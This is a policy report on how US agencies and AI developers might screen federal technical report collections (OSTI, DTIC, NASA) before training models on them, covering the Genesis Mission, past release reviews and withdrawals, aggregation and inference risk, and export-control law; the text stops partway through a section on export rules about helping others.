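# Screening government scientific collections before training AI models on them

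## Federal scientific collections and their use in training AI models

The United States government has paid for scientific and engineering research for more than a century and has kept the resulting reports. Three of the largest collections are held by the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), and NASA, through its technical reports server. Together they hold millions of records. Most cover ordinary subjects such as how steel cracks, how air moves over a wing, or how soil drains, and anyone can read a large share of them online.

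Since late 2025 the federal government has been preparing holdings like these for a second use, training AI models. An agency that takes part has to screen its collection, which means deciding which parts may be used for training, by whom and on what terms. An official presumably cleared each public report for release at some point, but that review considered only whether the public could see that one report. A model trained on a million reports together can answer questions that no single report addresses, and it remains unclear whether this creates misuse risks that the existing rules miss. The question is most pressing for one technique, in which developers have a model write questions from public reports and then train a model to answer them by trial and error.

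### What the collections hold

OSTI dates from 1947 and keeps the research output of the Energy Department and its predecessors, including the Atomic Energy Commission. Its public site lists roughly three million records: technical reports, journal articles, conference papers, theses, patents, datasets and software. OSTI also manages classified and otherwise restricted reports, which do not appear there. NASA's server has more than half a million records, including some from the aeronautics committee that preceded the agency and began work in 1915. DTIC holds several million records, but the public can see only some of them. Government staff and registered contractors can access more, and classified material is on separate networks.

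These figures are rounded, and they overstate the amount of usable text. A record is often just a citation, with the paper behind a publisher's paywall or not yet digitized. Many older reports exist only as scanned pages, which must be converted with text recognition software that introduces errors.

These collections are not hard to copy in bulk. OSTI and NASA both have documented public interfaces that let a program request records in batches and follow links to the full texts. DTIC's public search is better suited to finding single reports, but the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, hosts large copies of both NASA's and DTIC's public holdings. An agency that screens its own copy, or withdraws a report from its site, therefore controls only that copy. It can still decide what to clean, organise and give to a model developer, which is a large part of the value.

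### What the Genesis Mission order requires

On 24 November 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which created the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to apply AI to science. In the order, Trump calls federal scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world and directs that they be used to build scientific models and AI agents.

Section 3(a)(v) requires the Secretary of Energy to provide "secure access to appropriate datasets" through the American Science and Security Platform, the programme's shared computing system. The datasets may be proprietary, federally curated or open, and they include synthetic data made with the department's computers. Access must respect classification, privacy and intellectual property protections. Questions and answers that a model generates from old reports are synthetic data in the ordinary sense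 of the term, so on a plain reading the clause covers them when the department's computers produce them. It probably does not cover them when a partner company produces them from public reports on its own computers.

Section 3(d) gave the Secretary 120 days, until 24 March 2026, to choose an initial set of data and model assets, a task that includes digitising, standardising and labelling them and tracking their origins. The Secretary also had to draw up a plan for bringing in datasets from other agencies, universities, federally funded research and approved companies. The only safeguard in that subsection is "appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures". Cybersecurity protects data from theft but does not limit what an authorised user could learn from it.

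Section 5(c)(iii) requires the Secretary to set uniform and stringent rules for how non-federal collaborators access datasets, models and computers, including measures that make them comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. The next clause adds vetting of users. These are substantial safeguards for restricted data, but they do much less for reports already on a public website, because such reports are normally unclassified and export law generally doesn't restrict published information. A partner could comply fully without having to consider what a million public reports might reveal in combination.

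Trump's order directs officials to gather, connect and protect datasets, but it does not require anyone to consider whether items that are harmless singly might become sensitive in combination, or whether a model could infer from them something that none of them states. This omission should not be read as permission, because the phrase "applicable classification" brings in whatever the classification rules already require for compilations, and a five-page directive would not be expected to contain detailed screening procedures. The White House had addressed the subject before, in a 2023 order on AI, now revoked, that dealt with the risks of releasing federal data.

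### Where the programme stands in late 2026

The programme has grown quickly. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined and federal commitments had passed $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). At a summit that month, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed a further $800 million or more. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 projects in the first awards. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4, and the teams get access to AI models from industry partners. By 8 October the first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

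The order also allowed 270 days (until 21 August 2026) for a first working demonstration of the platform on at least one challenge, and one year for a report to the President. In late November, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) covered the first-year review by Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme. Gil described a future "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that the office was diverting research money to Genesis.

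The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) dates the first agreements with AI companies to 18 December 2025. They are memorandums of understanding, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), and the signatories had either answered a government request for information or already had projects with the laboratories. They included Anthropic, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Cerebras, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Participation may have changed since then, as a 2026 Department of Energy list of partner organisations does not include Anthropic. A memorandum of this kind records an intention to work together and usually does not transfer data. The terms on which a company may train on a given collection would have to come in a later agreement.

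On 7 August 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, the part of the programme most relevant to the central question. The department aims to produce a family of scientific models with open weights. This means that anyone may download the numbers that make up a trained model, run the model and retrain it. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with the American developer Arcee AI.

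The Department of Energy (2026) uses the initiative's contribution portal to ask universities, laboratories and companies for scientific text for training AI models, and separately for worked examples, reinforcement-learning tasks and the scoring tools that go with them. New deadlines should come about every three months. Reviewers assess each offer at five gates: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. No gate is labeled as a misuse review. "Rights and handling" could include one, and reviewers may well ask about misuse anyway, but applicants would not learn from the page that anyone will check for it.

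The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says the laboratories will run the model in isolated test environments, log every run, and have people approve decisions on safety, security and publication. The first areas of work are low-risk, such as modernising old scientific code, materials science and energy systems. But the weights will be released to the public, and the laboratories' logs and approvals will not cover use elsewhere. The department acknowledges that any institution running the model must design and enforce its own controls.

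### The challenge that left the list

The order also called for a list of at least 20 national challenges for the programme to work on. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported the department's first version, which had 26, on 13 February. One of them, "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research", bears directly on old government records.

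The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes an archive of classified and unclassified material covering more than eight decades, much of which survives only as notes, print or photographs. The department proposed using AI to turn this material into searchable data in a secure central archive, starting with the most valuable records, with access controls that work across classification levels. This is a serious approach to keeping classified material away from people without clearance. However, the entry on the archive, where an outside reader would look for such a discussion, does not address whether the unclassified material might become more sensitive once it is searchable and cross-referenced.

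More than 15 agencies produced a later list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which has 33 challenges, including childhood cancer and veterans' health. Its table of contents does not include the historic records challenge. The document is undated but probably comes from between July and September 2026. Its challenge titles match almost word for word those the White House announced on 22 July 2026, and the programme's main web page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), dates the accompanying challenges page to 11 September.

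Neither the later list nor the July announcement gives a reason for the omission. The order provided for an expanded list that would include other agencies' proposals, which explains the additions but not the loss. Some February challenges merged into others, and most kept their names, but the historic records challenge and one on cutting red tape in nuclear production have no obvious successor. The evidence is too thin to conclude that someone reconsidered digitising the archive. One of the later deterrence challenges still involves using historical stockpile information. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* adds that the 26 challenges came largely from projects already under way at the national laboratories, and such projects could continue after being dropped from the list. The work most likely carries on in some form under other headings, with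 less public description than before.

NASA (2026) joined the programme on 22 July, and its main data challenge concerns more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes, orbiters, landers and satellites. The reports server does not appear in NASA's entries on the later list.

### A running example and the terms

Suppose a public works agency has publicly released one million engineering reports since 1950, on bridges, road surfaces, pumps, fans and paint. None of the reports was ever secret. A developer wants to train a model on them.

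The developer could start with pretraining, in which a model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. After training on enough paint reports, the model gets better at completing a sentence about how salt affects steel. The agency's reports would be a small part of the text, and the model may barely learn a fact that appears in only one of them.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to change how the model behaves. The developer might take 5,000 sets of rough inspection notes, pair each with a clear summary by an engineer, and train the model to produce summaries like those.

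In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times without being shown a good answer to copy. A program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. If the task is to calculate how loud a fan will be at a given speed, the program needs only the correct figure to compare against, and the model works out its own method.

RL needs many tasks with answers that a program can check. An easy way to get them is question generation, in which a model reads a source document and writes questions from it. Suppose a report states that paint A lasted 14 years by the sea and paint B lasted 9. One generated question might be "By what percentage did paint A outlast paint B?" The answer, 56%, is not in the report, so the model being trained has to calculate it and receives a reward for doing so.

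Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause serious harm that comes from using a model, compared with using the other means available. For example, if a beginner needs thirty hours to restore an old bicycle unaided, ten with a library and a search engine, and eight with a model as well, the model saves two hours, not twenty-two. This comparison favours developers who train models on public reports, because people can already consult those reports without the model.

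Aggregation risk, also called the mosaic effect, is the risk that individually harmless items become sensitive when combined. For example, any employee of a company might give out an office phone number, but the company would hesitate to publish a file listing every employee's number, job title, manager and desk, although each entry is harmless on its own.

Inference risk arises when a reader can work out a sensitive fact from documents that don't state it. For example, a pump maker might treat its pump's efficiency as a trade secret. One of the agency's reports gives the flow as 0.05 cubic metres per second and the pressure rise as 200 kilopascals, which multiply to 10 kilowatts of useful power. A maintenance report from another decade gives the power going into the pump as 12.5 kilowatts. Dividing the useful power by the input power gives an efficiency of 80%.

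Aggregation risk and inference risk call for different checks. A reviewer can look for aggregation risk by examining the assembled collection. Inference risk also depends on the reader, so a more capable model raises it even if the collection hasn't changed. A review done in 2015 could not have accounted for what models can infer in 2026.

The developer's project yields four products in turn, and the agency's original release decisions were about none of them:

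1. The assembled collection: a million reports in one place, cleaned and in one format. The agency can restrict this copy, though the originals stay public.
2. The generated questions and answers. If 200,000 of the reports yield three usable questions each, that makes 600,000 new items, many with answers printed in no report. They did not exist when anyone reviewed the reports.
3. The weights. Nobody can open them and read a report, although the model may reproduce passages. Once the developer publishes them there is no way to call them back, and whoever holds a copy can retrain it for another purpose.
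4. The model's outputs, which are its answers to whatever users ask. They have no fixed number, and each one comes into being only after every earlier review is over.

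## Establishing what review each document has already had

Screeners have to know the original release decisions before they can judge any of those four products. A report's presence on a government website is fairly weak evidence that anyone checked it for anything in particular. The paperwork that would show what was checked is often missing, or older than the rules the screener has to apply.

### From author to public release

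Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, and the laboratories check their own documents. According to OSTI's *Technical or Workshop Report*, a researcher submits a finished report and a catalogue entry through the laboratory's own process, which the site's information manager oversees. OSTI wrote that the department's 2024 rules required this manager to make sure staff had reviewed and marked each report before it left the site. OSTI receives around 50,000 products a year, not counting datasets, so it presumably relies on the laboratories' markings instead of repeating their reviews.

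The Department of Energy (2010) required a classification review of anything that might be classified, and a further review of anything that might be sensitive for other reasons, such as export control, nonproliferation or personal privacy. Individual sites add their own rules. UCOR, the contractor cleaning up the department's Oak Ridge site, requires its classification office to approve any release that touches a classified subject area, even if the information is old, according to UCOR's *Be sure public release items receive appropriate reviews*.

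A report that passes every check goes on the public site, and any other report gets a marking. The broadest marking is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which OSTI's *Protected STI* defines as information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Export-controlled technical data has its own marking, which OSTI says is meant to keep the data from foreign countries, organisations and individuals. Unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) is a statutory category that mostly covers the design and protection of nuclear facilities, and it reaches OSTI by a separate route.

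The Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) replaced the department's 2024 rules on 5 August 2026. It requires a releasing official to confirm each submission, and laboratories to notify the sponsoring office before they publish completed research on topics the department restricts. OSTI is also to collect more papers automatically from publishers and other repositories. The catalogue entry for a paper collected this way may not record the laboratory's review, in which case a screener would have to ask the laboratory.

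NASA requires technical, legal and export-control reviews before a paper leaves the agency, according to *Export Controls* (2014), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. An export administrator at the author's research centre, or a deputy, signs a form to confirm the export review. The current form, NF-1676, would be the most useful document for a screener because it records who approved public release.

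In the Defense Department, the office responsible for the work decides who may see a report and puts a distribution statement on its cover. There are six statements in the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), and each names an audience:

- A: anyone.
- B: US government agencies.
- C: US government agencies and their contractors.
- D: the Defense Department and its contractors.
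- E: the Defense Department only.
- F: whoever the responsible office approves.

The Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements* explains that a statement from B to F doesn't by itself make a report CUI. A screener therefore has to record the two markings separately.

Official information on military or national security matters goes through prepublication review. Under the Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019), a central office checks whether the material contains classified, export-controlled or otherwise protected information and whether it fits national and departmental policy. The department can also delegate clearance to the lowest level competent to judge the content, so anyone from a specialist in Washington to a local public affairs officer could have cleared a given report. The 2019 document was still on the department's official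 list, *DoW Issuances*, in late August 2026, by which time the department was using the name Department of War.

Statement A does not always mean that a report had a security review. The department exempts unclassified fundamental research from prepublication review, and reports from contracted fundamental research normally get Statement A. For those reports, a contracting officer determined in writing that the research was fundamental, but nobody in the government may have read the report itself for security.

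The defaults for unmarked reports are more cautious. A report that reaches DTIC without a distribution statement automatically gets Statement E, and the Defense Department treats an unmarked declassified report the same way until someone decides otherwise. OSTI notes that a declassified Energy Department report may also still be exempt from release on other grounds.

### What a release decision covered

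Each of these reviewers assessed a single document. In the running example, the person who cleared the pump report would have considered whether its flow and pressure figures were sensitive, but would have had little reason to look for a maintenance report from another decade.

Distribution statements were also written with human readers in mind. They specify who may receive a report, which works well enough when the recipient is an engineer who will read it. They are less suitable when a contractor uses the report to train a model, because they limit who gets the report but were not written to account for the model's later users. Statement A avoids this difficulty because it allows anyone to receive the report.

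Reviewers applied the rules of their day, which have since changed considerably. The Energy Department marked sensitive reports "Official Use Only" until it adopted CUI in 2022. It then waived the re-marking of old documents as long as the department keeps the information under its control and does not reuse it. Training a model on a restricted old report looks a lot like reuse, and giving the report to a partner company would end the department's control, so either step probably means the department must review and re-mark the report. The Defense Department has a similar exception for old material but requires staff to mark new derivative information if it qualifies as CUI. Questions that a model generates from an old restricted report seem to be derivative information.

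These changes matter only if the reviews took place, and a fair number at NASA did not. In a 2008 report that GAO cites, NASA's inspector general found that four research centres had released over 8% of their papers without an export review in 2005 and 2006. In NASA's own 2011 audits, about 20% of sampled documents from seven centres had not followed the release process. A 2013 review at one centre found that about 10% of releases had not been reviewed, partly because the export office lacked staff and partly because some authors deliberately avoided it.

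Even a signed approval may be less reliable than it appears. At one centre, two officials working less than full time on export control handled more than 2,000 publications in 2013, along with more than 3,000 foreign visitors. Some export administrators also told GAO that they had felt pressure from management and reversed their decisions. These findings don't show that harmful material got out, and GAO didn't assess whether the unreviewed papers broke export rules. But a screener shouldn't assume that a document was reviewed just because the agency requires a review.

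### When data count as public

Federal law has its own definition of public data. Under the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, a public data asset is one that the government has released or may release to the public. Young (2025), in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, set out how agencies should apply this. Shalanda Young directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the guidance is its memorandum M-25-05. In Young's reading, the law must permit the agency to disseminate the data, and at least one of the following must also hold:

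- the agency has already lawfully released the data;
- a law requires the agency to release them;
- the agency would hand them over in response to a freedom of information request.

So data can be a public data asset without being online anywhere, and data can be online without being a public data asset.

Young deals with two awkward cases in a footnote. Sometimes a release was lawful when an agency made it but would not be lawful today, and here the agency may decide for itself whether the label fits. Sometimes an agency released data lawfully but by accident, and here Young tells it not to apply the label on the strength of that disclosure alone. Young calls both situations rare. That may be right for datasets in general, but for old technical reports an agency may have no easy way of knowing. (Whether an accidental release counts as published information under export law is a separate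 legal question.)

It's also unclear whether a million scanned reports count as a data asset. Young limits the term to structured or semi-structured data in some logical grouping, and leaves agencies reasonable discretion in borderline cases. The catalogue of a reports collection surely qualifies, but the scanned reports might not. The 600,000 generated questions and answers in the running example would easily qualify if the agency kept them in a common structured format, and the agency would then have 90 days to add them to its inventory. Publishing them would be a separate decision with its own security factors.

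Young issued this guidance in the last week of the Biden administration, and any later administration can replace it. The underlying definition is in the statute and would still apply.

### Four times the government changed its mind

On 18 March 2013, Representative Frank Wolf responded to alleged security violations at NASA's Langley centre by calling on the agency to take down all its public technical data until every document had been through export review. Secrecy News' *NASA Technical Reports Database Goes Dark* (2013) reported that NASA took its entire reports server offline that week. The inspector general had reported on unreviewed papers five years earlier, but NASA did not take the server down until Wolf called for it.

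Heimerl and Dixon (2013), a NASA official and the manager of its contractor, worked out by email how to bring the server back. They had no way to search for approval forms, so the contractor's staff had to go through the documents by hand. Their messages and the follow-up from a colleague give these totals:

| Records | Number | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No full text, or a type that needs no form | about 816,000 | Restore without further review |
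| Full text with a recent approval form | 36,591 | Check the form; 31,511 showed export approval |
| Full text with no form, or a form from before 1997 | about 248,000 | Send to an export-control office for review |

About 516,000 of the records in the top row were only catalogue entries for images. Outside that row, NASA had roughly 285,000 full-text documents that needed proof of an export review, and it could find that proof for 11% of them. The rest weren't necessarily sensitive. Many had valid release forms from the 1960s onwards, but NASA's older forms generally had no place to record an export-control approval.

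The contractor quoted about $37,000, or roughly a dollar per record, to check the recent forms for a ticked box and a signature, without rereading the reports. The quote for the 248,000 documents was $0, but only because export-control staff would do the work. By GAO's figures, NASA's centres and headquarters carried out about 18,900 reviews of papers in 2013. At that rate, the backlog would have taken about thirteen years to clear, even with no new papers to review. Old reports may well be quicker to review than new ones, but the work would probably still take years.

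Even the definition of a valid form changed during the project. On 29 March NASA told the contractor to reject every earlier version of NF-1676, and on 1 April headquarters agreed to accept any version with an export approval and signature. An agency screening a collection for training would benefit from deciding what counts as a valid form before it starts.

Steven Aftergood, who ran a government secrecy project at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reported in *NASA Technical Report Database Partly Back Online* (2013) that the server was partly back by 9 May, with hundreds of thousands of documents still withheld. The Government Printing Office also suspended its links to unreviewed reports, according to FAS's *GPO Suspends Public Access to Some NASA Records* (2013). Aftergood thought NASA should have searched for controlled information and removed only that. His objection is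 hard to dispute for the weeks when everything was offline, but a targeted search would have needed a way to recognise controlled information across a quarter of a million documents.

The Energy Department had a similar problem with paper records. In 1995 President Bill Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most records more than 25 years old, and they opened boxes of them in bulk. Some boxes held Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, which other agencies had no power to declassify. Energy Department reviewers found such pages in files that were already open to researchers. Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring a plan to prevent further releases, and another in 1999 that extended the work to records agencies had already declassified. By 2006 the department had surveyed roughly 200 million pages, at a cost of about $22 million, and had identified some 6,600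 pages containing protected nuclear information. That was about one page in 30,000, and because such pages were so rare, each cost more than $3,000 on average to find.

After the attacks of September 2001, agencies withdrew reports because officials had become more worried about who might read them. In January 2002 the New York Times reported that the government was still selling old technical reports relevant to weapons. By mid-February, according to the same newspaper, officials had withdrawn more than 6,600 documents. Los Alamos National Laboratory also closed its online report library to the public. The reports themselves hadn't changed, so the original reviewers hadn't necessarily made a mistake. The harm is hard to measure in dollars, but much of it fell on researchers, who lost access to ordinary reports along with the few that had caused the concern.

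In March 2006 the US government opened a website where it posted thousands of documents captured in Iraq, under pressure from members of Congress who wanted the public to help interpret them. United Nations weapons inspectors objected to some of the documents that spring, and officials removed those but left the rest online. In November, after further objections from weapons experts and questions from the New York Times, the government closed the whole site. The documents had been available for up to eight months. The public lost access to the entire collection, and the government could not find out who had copied what.

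NASA mostly lacked evidence that its documents had been reviewed. In the Energy Department's case and on the Iraqi site, sensitive content got past whatever review there was, and specialists found it after release. A screener should therefore check who reviewed a document, as well as whether anyone did. An archivist's approval to open a box is poor evidence that it contains no sensitive nuclear information, and an export officer's signature is poor evidence that a document contains no sensitive biology.

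### What to record for each document

For each document, a screener should record at least the following:

- The exact copy, including its version, where it came from and when, with a digital fingerprint so that staff can match other copies to it.
- The person or office that approved release, the date, and the form they used.
- What they checked, with a separate entry for classification, export control, CUI, UCNI and any restrictions from a contract.
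- The marking at release and the marking now, with the date on which someone last confirmed it with the originating office.
- Any later correction, withdrawal or change of classification, and any sign that the release was accidental.
- How the screener knows all this. Seeing a signed form is much better than inferring approval from a web address.
- Every training set and training run that used the document.

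The entries for what reviewers checked need more options than yes and no. "Exempt" is the right answer for a fundamental-research report that nobody had to review. Young's inventory rules also separate cases where the agency cannot determine the answer from cases where it has not yet tried. A screener could copy that distinction so that the next person knows whether looking again is worth the effort.

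Most of this work is cheap. At NASA's 2013 price, checking a million forms would cost about $1 million, and software could probably now do most of the reading for less. Deciding what to do about documents with no form costs more. Excluding them all would be a mistake, because NASA would have lost about nine tenths of the full-text documents that needed a form. An agency whose reports cover subjects like bridges and paint would lose a large and mostly harmless collection. It seems better to record that the form is missing and have specialists concentrate on subjects where a missed review could matter.

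### What withdrawal can achieve

An agency that takes down a report it should not have released can't recover the copies already made. Aftergood passed on an observation from the website NASA Watch that foreign sites had mirrored much of NASA's collection and that some of the withheld reports were for sale in print on eBay. The Defense Department requires the responsible office to tell DTIC and other known holders when a marking changes. This helps within the government, but the notice won't reach an unknown person who downloaded the report years earlier.

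Withdrawal can also make matters worse. If the government removes a handful of reports from a large collection, anyone with an older copy can see which ones it considers dangerous. Removing everything, as NASA did, avoids that signal but blocks a great deal of harmless work. It also encourages people to keep their own copies, as Secrecy News advised its readers to do at the time.

Withdrawing a report still has some value when copies exist elsewhere. It makes the report harder for casual searchers to find and keeps developers from getting the agency's cleaned-up version. A determined developer could use a mirror, but would have to find the report first and pay to prepare the text.

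All of this works only if the agency acts before the training run. If it discovers a problem afterwards, it can delete the report from the collection, discard the questions generated from it, and ask partners to do the same if it kept a record of who received the material, but these steps don't change model weights that a developer has already published.

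## Applying export controls to published technical information

NASA took its reports server offline in 2013 because it could not show that export-control staff had reviewed the documents. But once a report is lawfully public, US export law mostly stops applying to the information in it. A developer who trains a model only on public reports can usually rely on this exclusion. The exclusion does not cover everything a developer might do for a foreign customer. It is also harder to apply to generated questions and model outputs, because officials wrote it with documents in mind.

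### Three regimes and what they leave out

Three sets of US rules control technical information that goes abroad:

| Rules | Agency | What they control | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Goods, software and technology with civilian or mixed uses, and some military items | Published information and the results of fundamental research |
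| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | State Department | Weapons and other military items, technical data about them, and related services | Information in the public domain |
| Part 810 | Energy Department | Assistance and technology for foreign nuclear activities, especially making the material used in reactors and weapons | Publicly available information and technology, and the results of fundamental research |

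Under section 734.7 of the EAR, reproduced in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology counts as published when someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Posting it on an open website or putting it in a public library is enough. Published technology is not "subject to the EAR", so the ordinary licensing rules don't apply to it, but other laws might. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, a guide for its researchers, warns that sending even public information to a country under sanctions may require a licence.

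Unpublished technology doesn't always need a licence either. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and puts everything else subject to the EAR in a category called EAR99, which can go to most countries without a licence. Most of the information on bridges, paint and pumps held by the public works agency in the running example would probably be EAR99 even if the agency had never released it.

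Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research from the EAR. Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The researchers must also intend to publish the results. Review before publication can mean that this requirement is not met, but BIS makes an exception for scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres, including the national laboratories, when the review is part of the institution's own release system. If a researcher or company later decides to keep the results private, the results become subject to the EAR.

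The ITAR reach a similar result through different definitions. Section 120.33 defines the technical data that the State Department controls, and it excludes information in the public domain. Section 120.34 defines that term, which has nothing to do with copyright here. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020), which has the same definition of technical data under an older section number, also excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. Both exclusions therefore cover a munitions engineer's textbook on fluid flow.

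Part 810 covers a narrower field. It implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids anyone from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation from the Secretary of Energy. Some assistance to some countries is already authorised, and the rest needs specific approval. None of these exclusions covers Restricted Data, because each applies only to unclassified information.

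### Reports released by mistake

A report that an agency posted by accident probably counts as public under the EAR. Section 734.7 depends on whether the public can get the information and does not require an authorised release. An older BIS answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) supports this reading. A researcher asked whether it mattered that an Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. BIS replied that the paper was outside the EAR, but that publishing in breach of the grant could bring penalties under other laws.

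The ITAR are stricter. They allow information to enter the public domain in several ways, such as through bookshops and libraries, but the one that best fits a government website is unlimited release "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency" (NASA, *ITAR Definitions*). In *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the State Department proposed stating explicitly that data released without authorisation are not in the public domain, and that anyone who spreads them further while knowing this commits a violation. The department left that change out of the revisions it adopted in 2016, but it had described the authorisation requirement as existing law.

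A missing release form is therefore a bigger problem for a report on a military or space subject than for one on road surfaces. If NASA never approved the release of a report containing controlled technical data, the report's legal status is doubtful even after ten years online. A screener can concentrate on reports about subjects on the munitions list, which should be a small part of most civilian collections.

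### Deemed exports

BIS treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The State Department has a similar rule but counts every citizenship the person holds or has held. Neither agency treats a lawful permanent resident of the United States as a foreign person.

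In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of offences that included violating export controls by giving two foreign graduate students access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. Working at a university did not protect Roth, because the exclusion for research depends on the terms of the work, not where it is done.

AI companies employ many foreign engineers, and none of them needs a licence to read a public report. A licence may be needed when a company receives restricted reports alongside public ones, or when a restricted report is mistakenly filed as public. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a release as an inspection that reveals the technology to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it. An engineer who only maintains the training computers has probably received no restricted technology, while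 one who reads samples to check their quality may have. A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by recording which staff can open which files.

### Why the law leaves public information alone

The policy dates mainly from the Cold War. In the early 1980s some officials wanted to restrict unclassified research that might help the Soviet Union. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, under which the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government must use classification unless a statute provides otherwise. Later administrations reaffirmed the policy. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, which BIS proposed in 2015, described the exclusions for published information and fundamental research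 as long-standing positions of both Commerce and State.

The directive protects less of a federal collection than it might seem to, because maintenance records and contractor test reports are often not fundamental research. Those that aren't depend on the separate exclusion for published information.

Export controls on technical information raise constitutional concerns. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that the ITAR violated the First Amendment so far as they required private scientists to get a licence before disclosing their own ideas about cryptography. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged similar controls on encryption source code. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The courts have been less protective of people who send military data abroad. In *United States v. Posey* (1989), an appeals court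 upheld the conviction of a man who had conspired to export military technical data to South Africa, rejecting his defence that Americans could get the same information through freedom of information requests.

These concerns limit what the government can forbid a private developer to publish, but they hardly affect what the government does with its own property. An agency that declines to clean, organise and hand over a million reports restricts nobody's speech, so conditions on supplying a collection are much easier to defend legally than an export rule about what people may do with reports they already have.

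### Whether a compilation loses the exclusion

Suppose each of a million reports counts as published. Could the collection still be controlled because of what the reports reveal together?

On the text alone, gathering published items into a collection doesn't remove the exclusion from any of them. Section 734.7 has two exceptions, one for certain encryption software and one for computer files ready to load into a machine that makes firearms. Neither exception covers compilations. The ITAR's definition of the public domain and Part 810's definitions of publicly available information and technology also contain no rule about compilations.

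One older BIS answer that might look like a counterexample was based on price. In *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a company described technical handbooks that cost about $500 each to publish and sold for about $15,000. BIS answered that they were subject to the EAR because the price was above the cost of reproduction and distribution, and it would presumably have given the same answer about a handbook on a single process. BIS dropped that price test when it rewrote the definition in 2016, so a company can now charge any price as long as anyone may buy the product and pass on what it contains.

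The firearm exception is a better guide to what BIS could do. It applies to information already on the internet when the file is ready for a machine to use. Similarly, the EAR does not cover a printed book of encryption source code but can cover the same code in electronic form. BIS has therefore accepted that converting public information into a more usable form can justify control. But it wrote an express exception each time, and it has not written one into section 734.7 for searchable collections or training data.

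The case for leaving compilations out of export controls is fairly strong. A foreign government can download the same reports and assemble them itself, so a licence requirement would mostly burden lawful users. An exporter would also have no obvious way to tell at what point a collection became controlled. However, assembling and cleaning a large collection is expensive, and an adversary that would otherwise need years to do this benefits from receiving it finished. The size of the benefit depends on the subject and on how much of the work software can now do.

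Agencies can also give their position on specific cases that the general definitions don't settle. BIS issues advisory opinions, and the State Department decides whether a doubtful item is under its jurisdiction. A developer with a collection on a sensitive subject would do better to ask the agencies than to rely on the fact that the regulations don't mention compilations.

### Rules about helping people

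Some export rules depend on what a person does for someone else, and these can apply even if all the information involved is public.

BIS lists certain activities of "US persons, wherever located" as themselves subject to the EAR, with details in section 744.6. Without a licence, an American person or company may not support work on nuclear explosives or missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The section also covers some military intelligence uses. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist such work, and the rule has no exception for help that draws only on published sources.

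The main limit is knowledge. BIS's definition includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS may infer knowledge from someone's deliberate avoidance of the facts. That still leaves a large difference between these situations:

- A developer trains a custom model on public engineering reports for a customer it knows to be part of a foreign missile programme. It needs a licence, however harmless each report is.
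- A developer runs a general model on its own servers, and its staff find that one account belongs to such a programme. It had no relevant knowledge before, but it does now, and should stop serving the account.
- A developer publishes weights that anyone can download. It knows that some stranger might misuse them, as the publisher of a chemistry textbook does. This kind of general awareness is probably not enough.

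BIS can also notify a company that a particular activity needs a licence, so that what the company knew is no longer in dispute. In May 2025, it applied these ideas to AI in a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that US persons might need a licence to support model training for companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, if those persons know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The law firm Akin describes the statement in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

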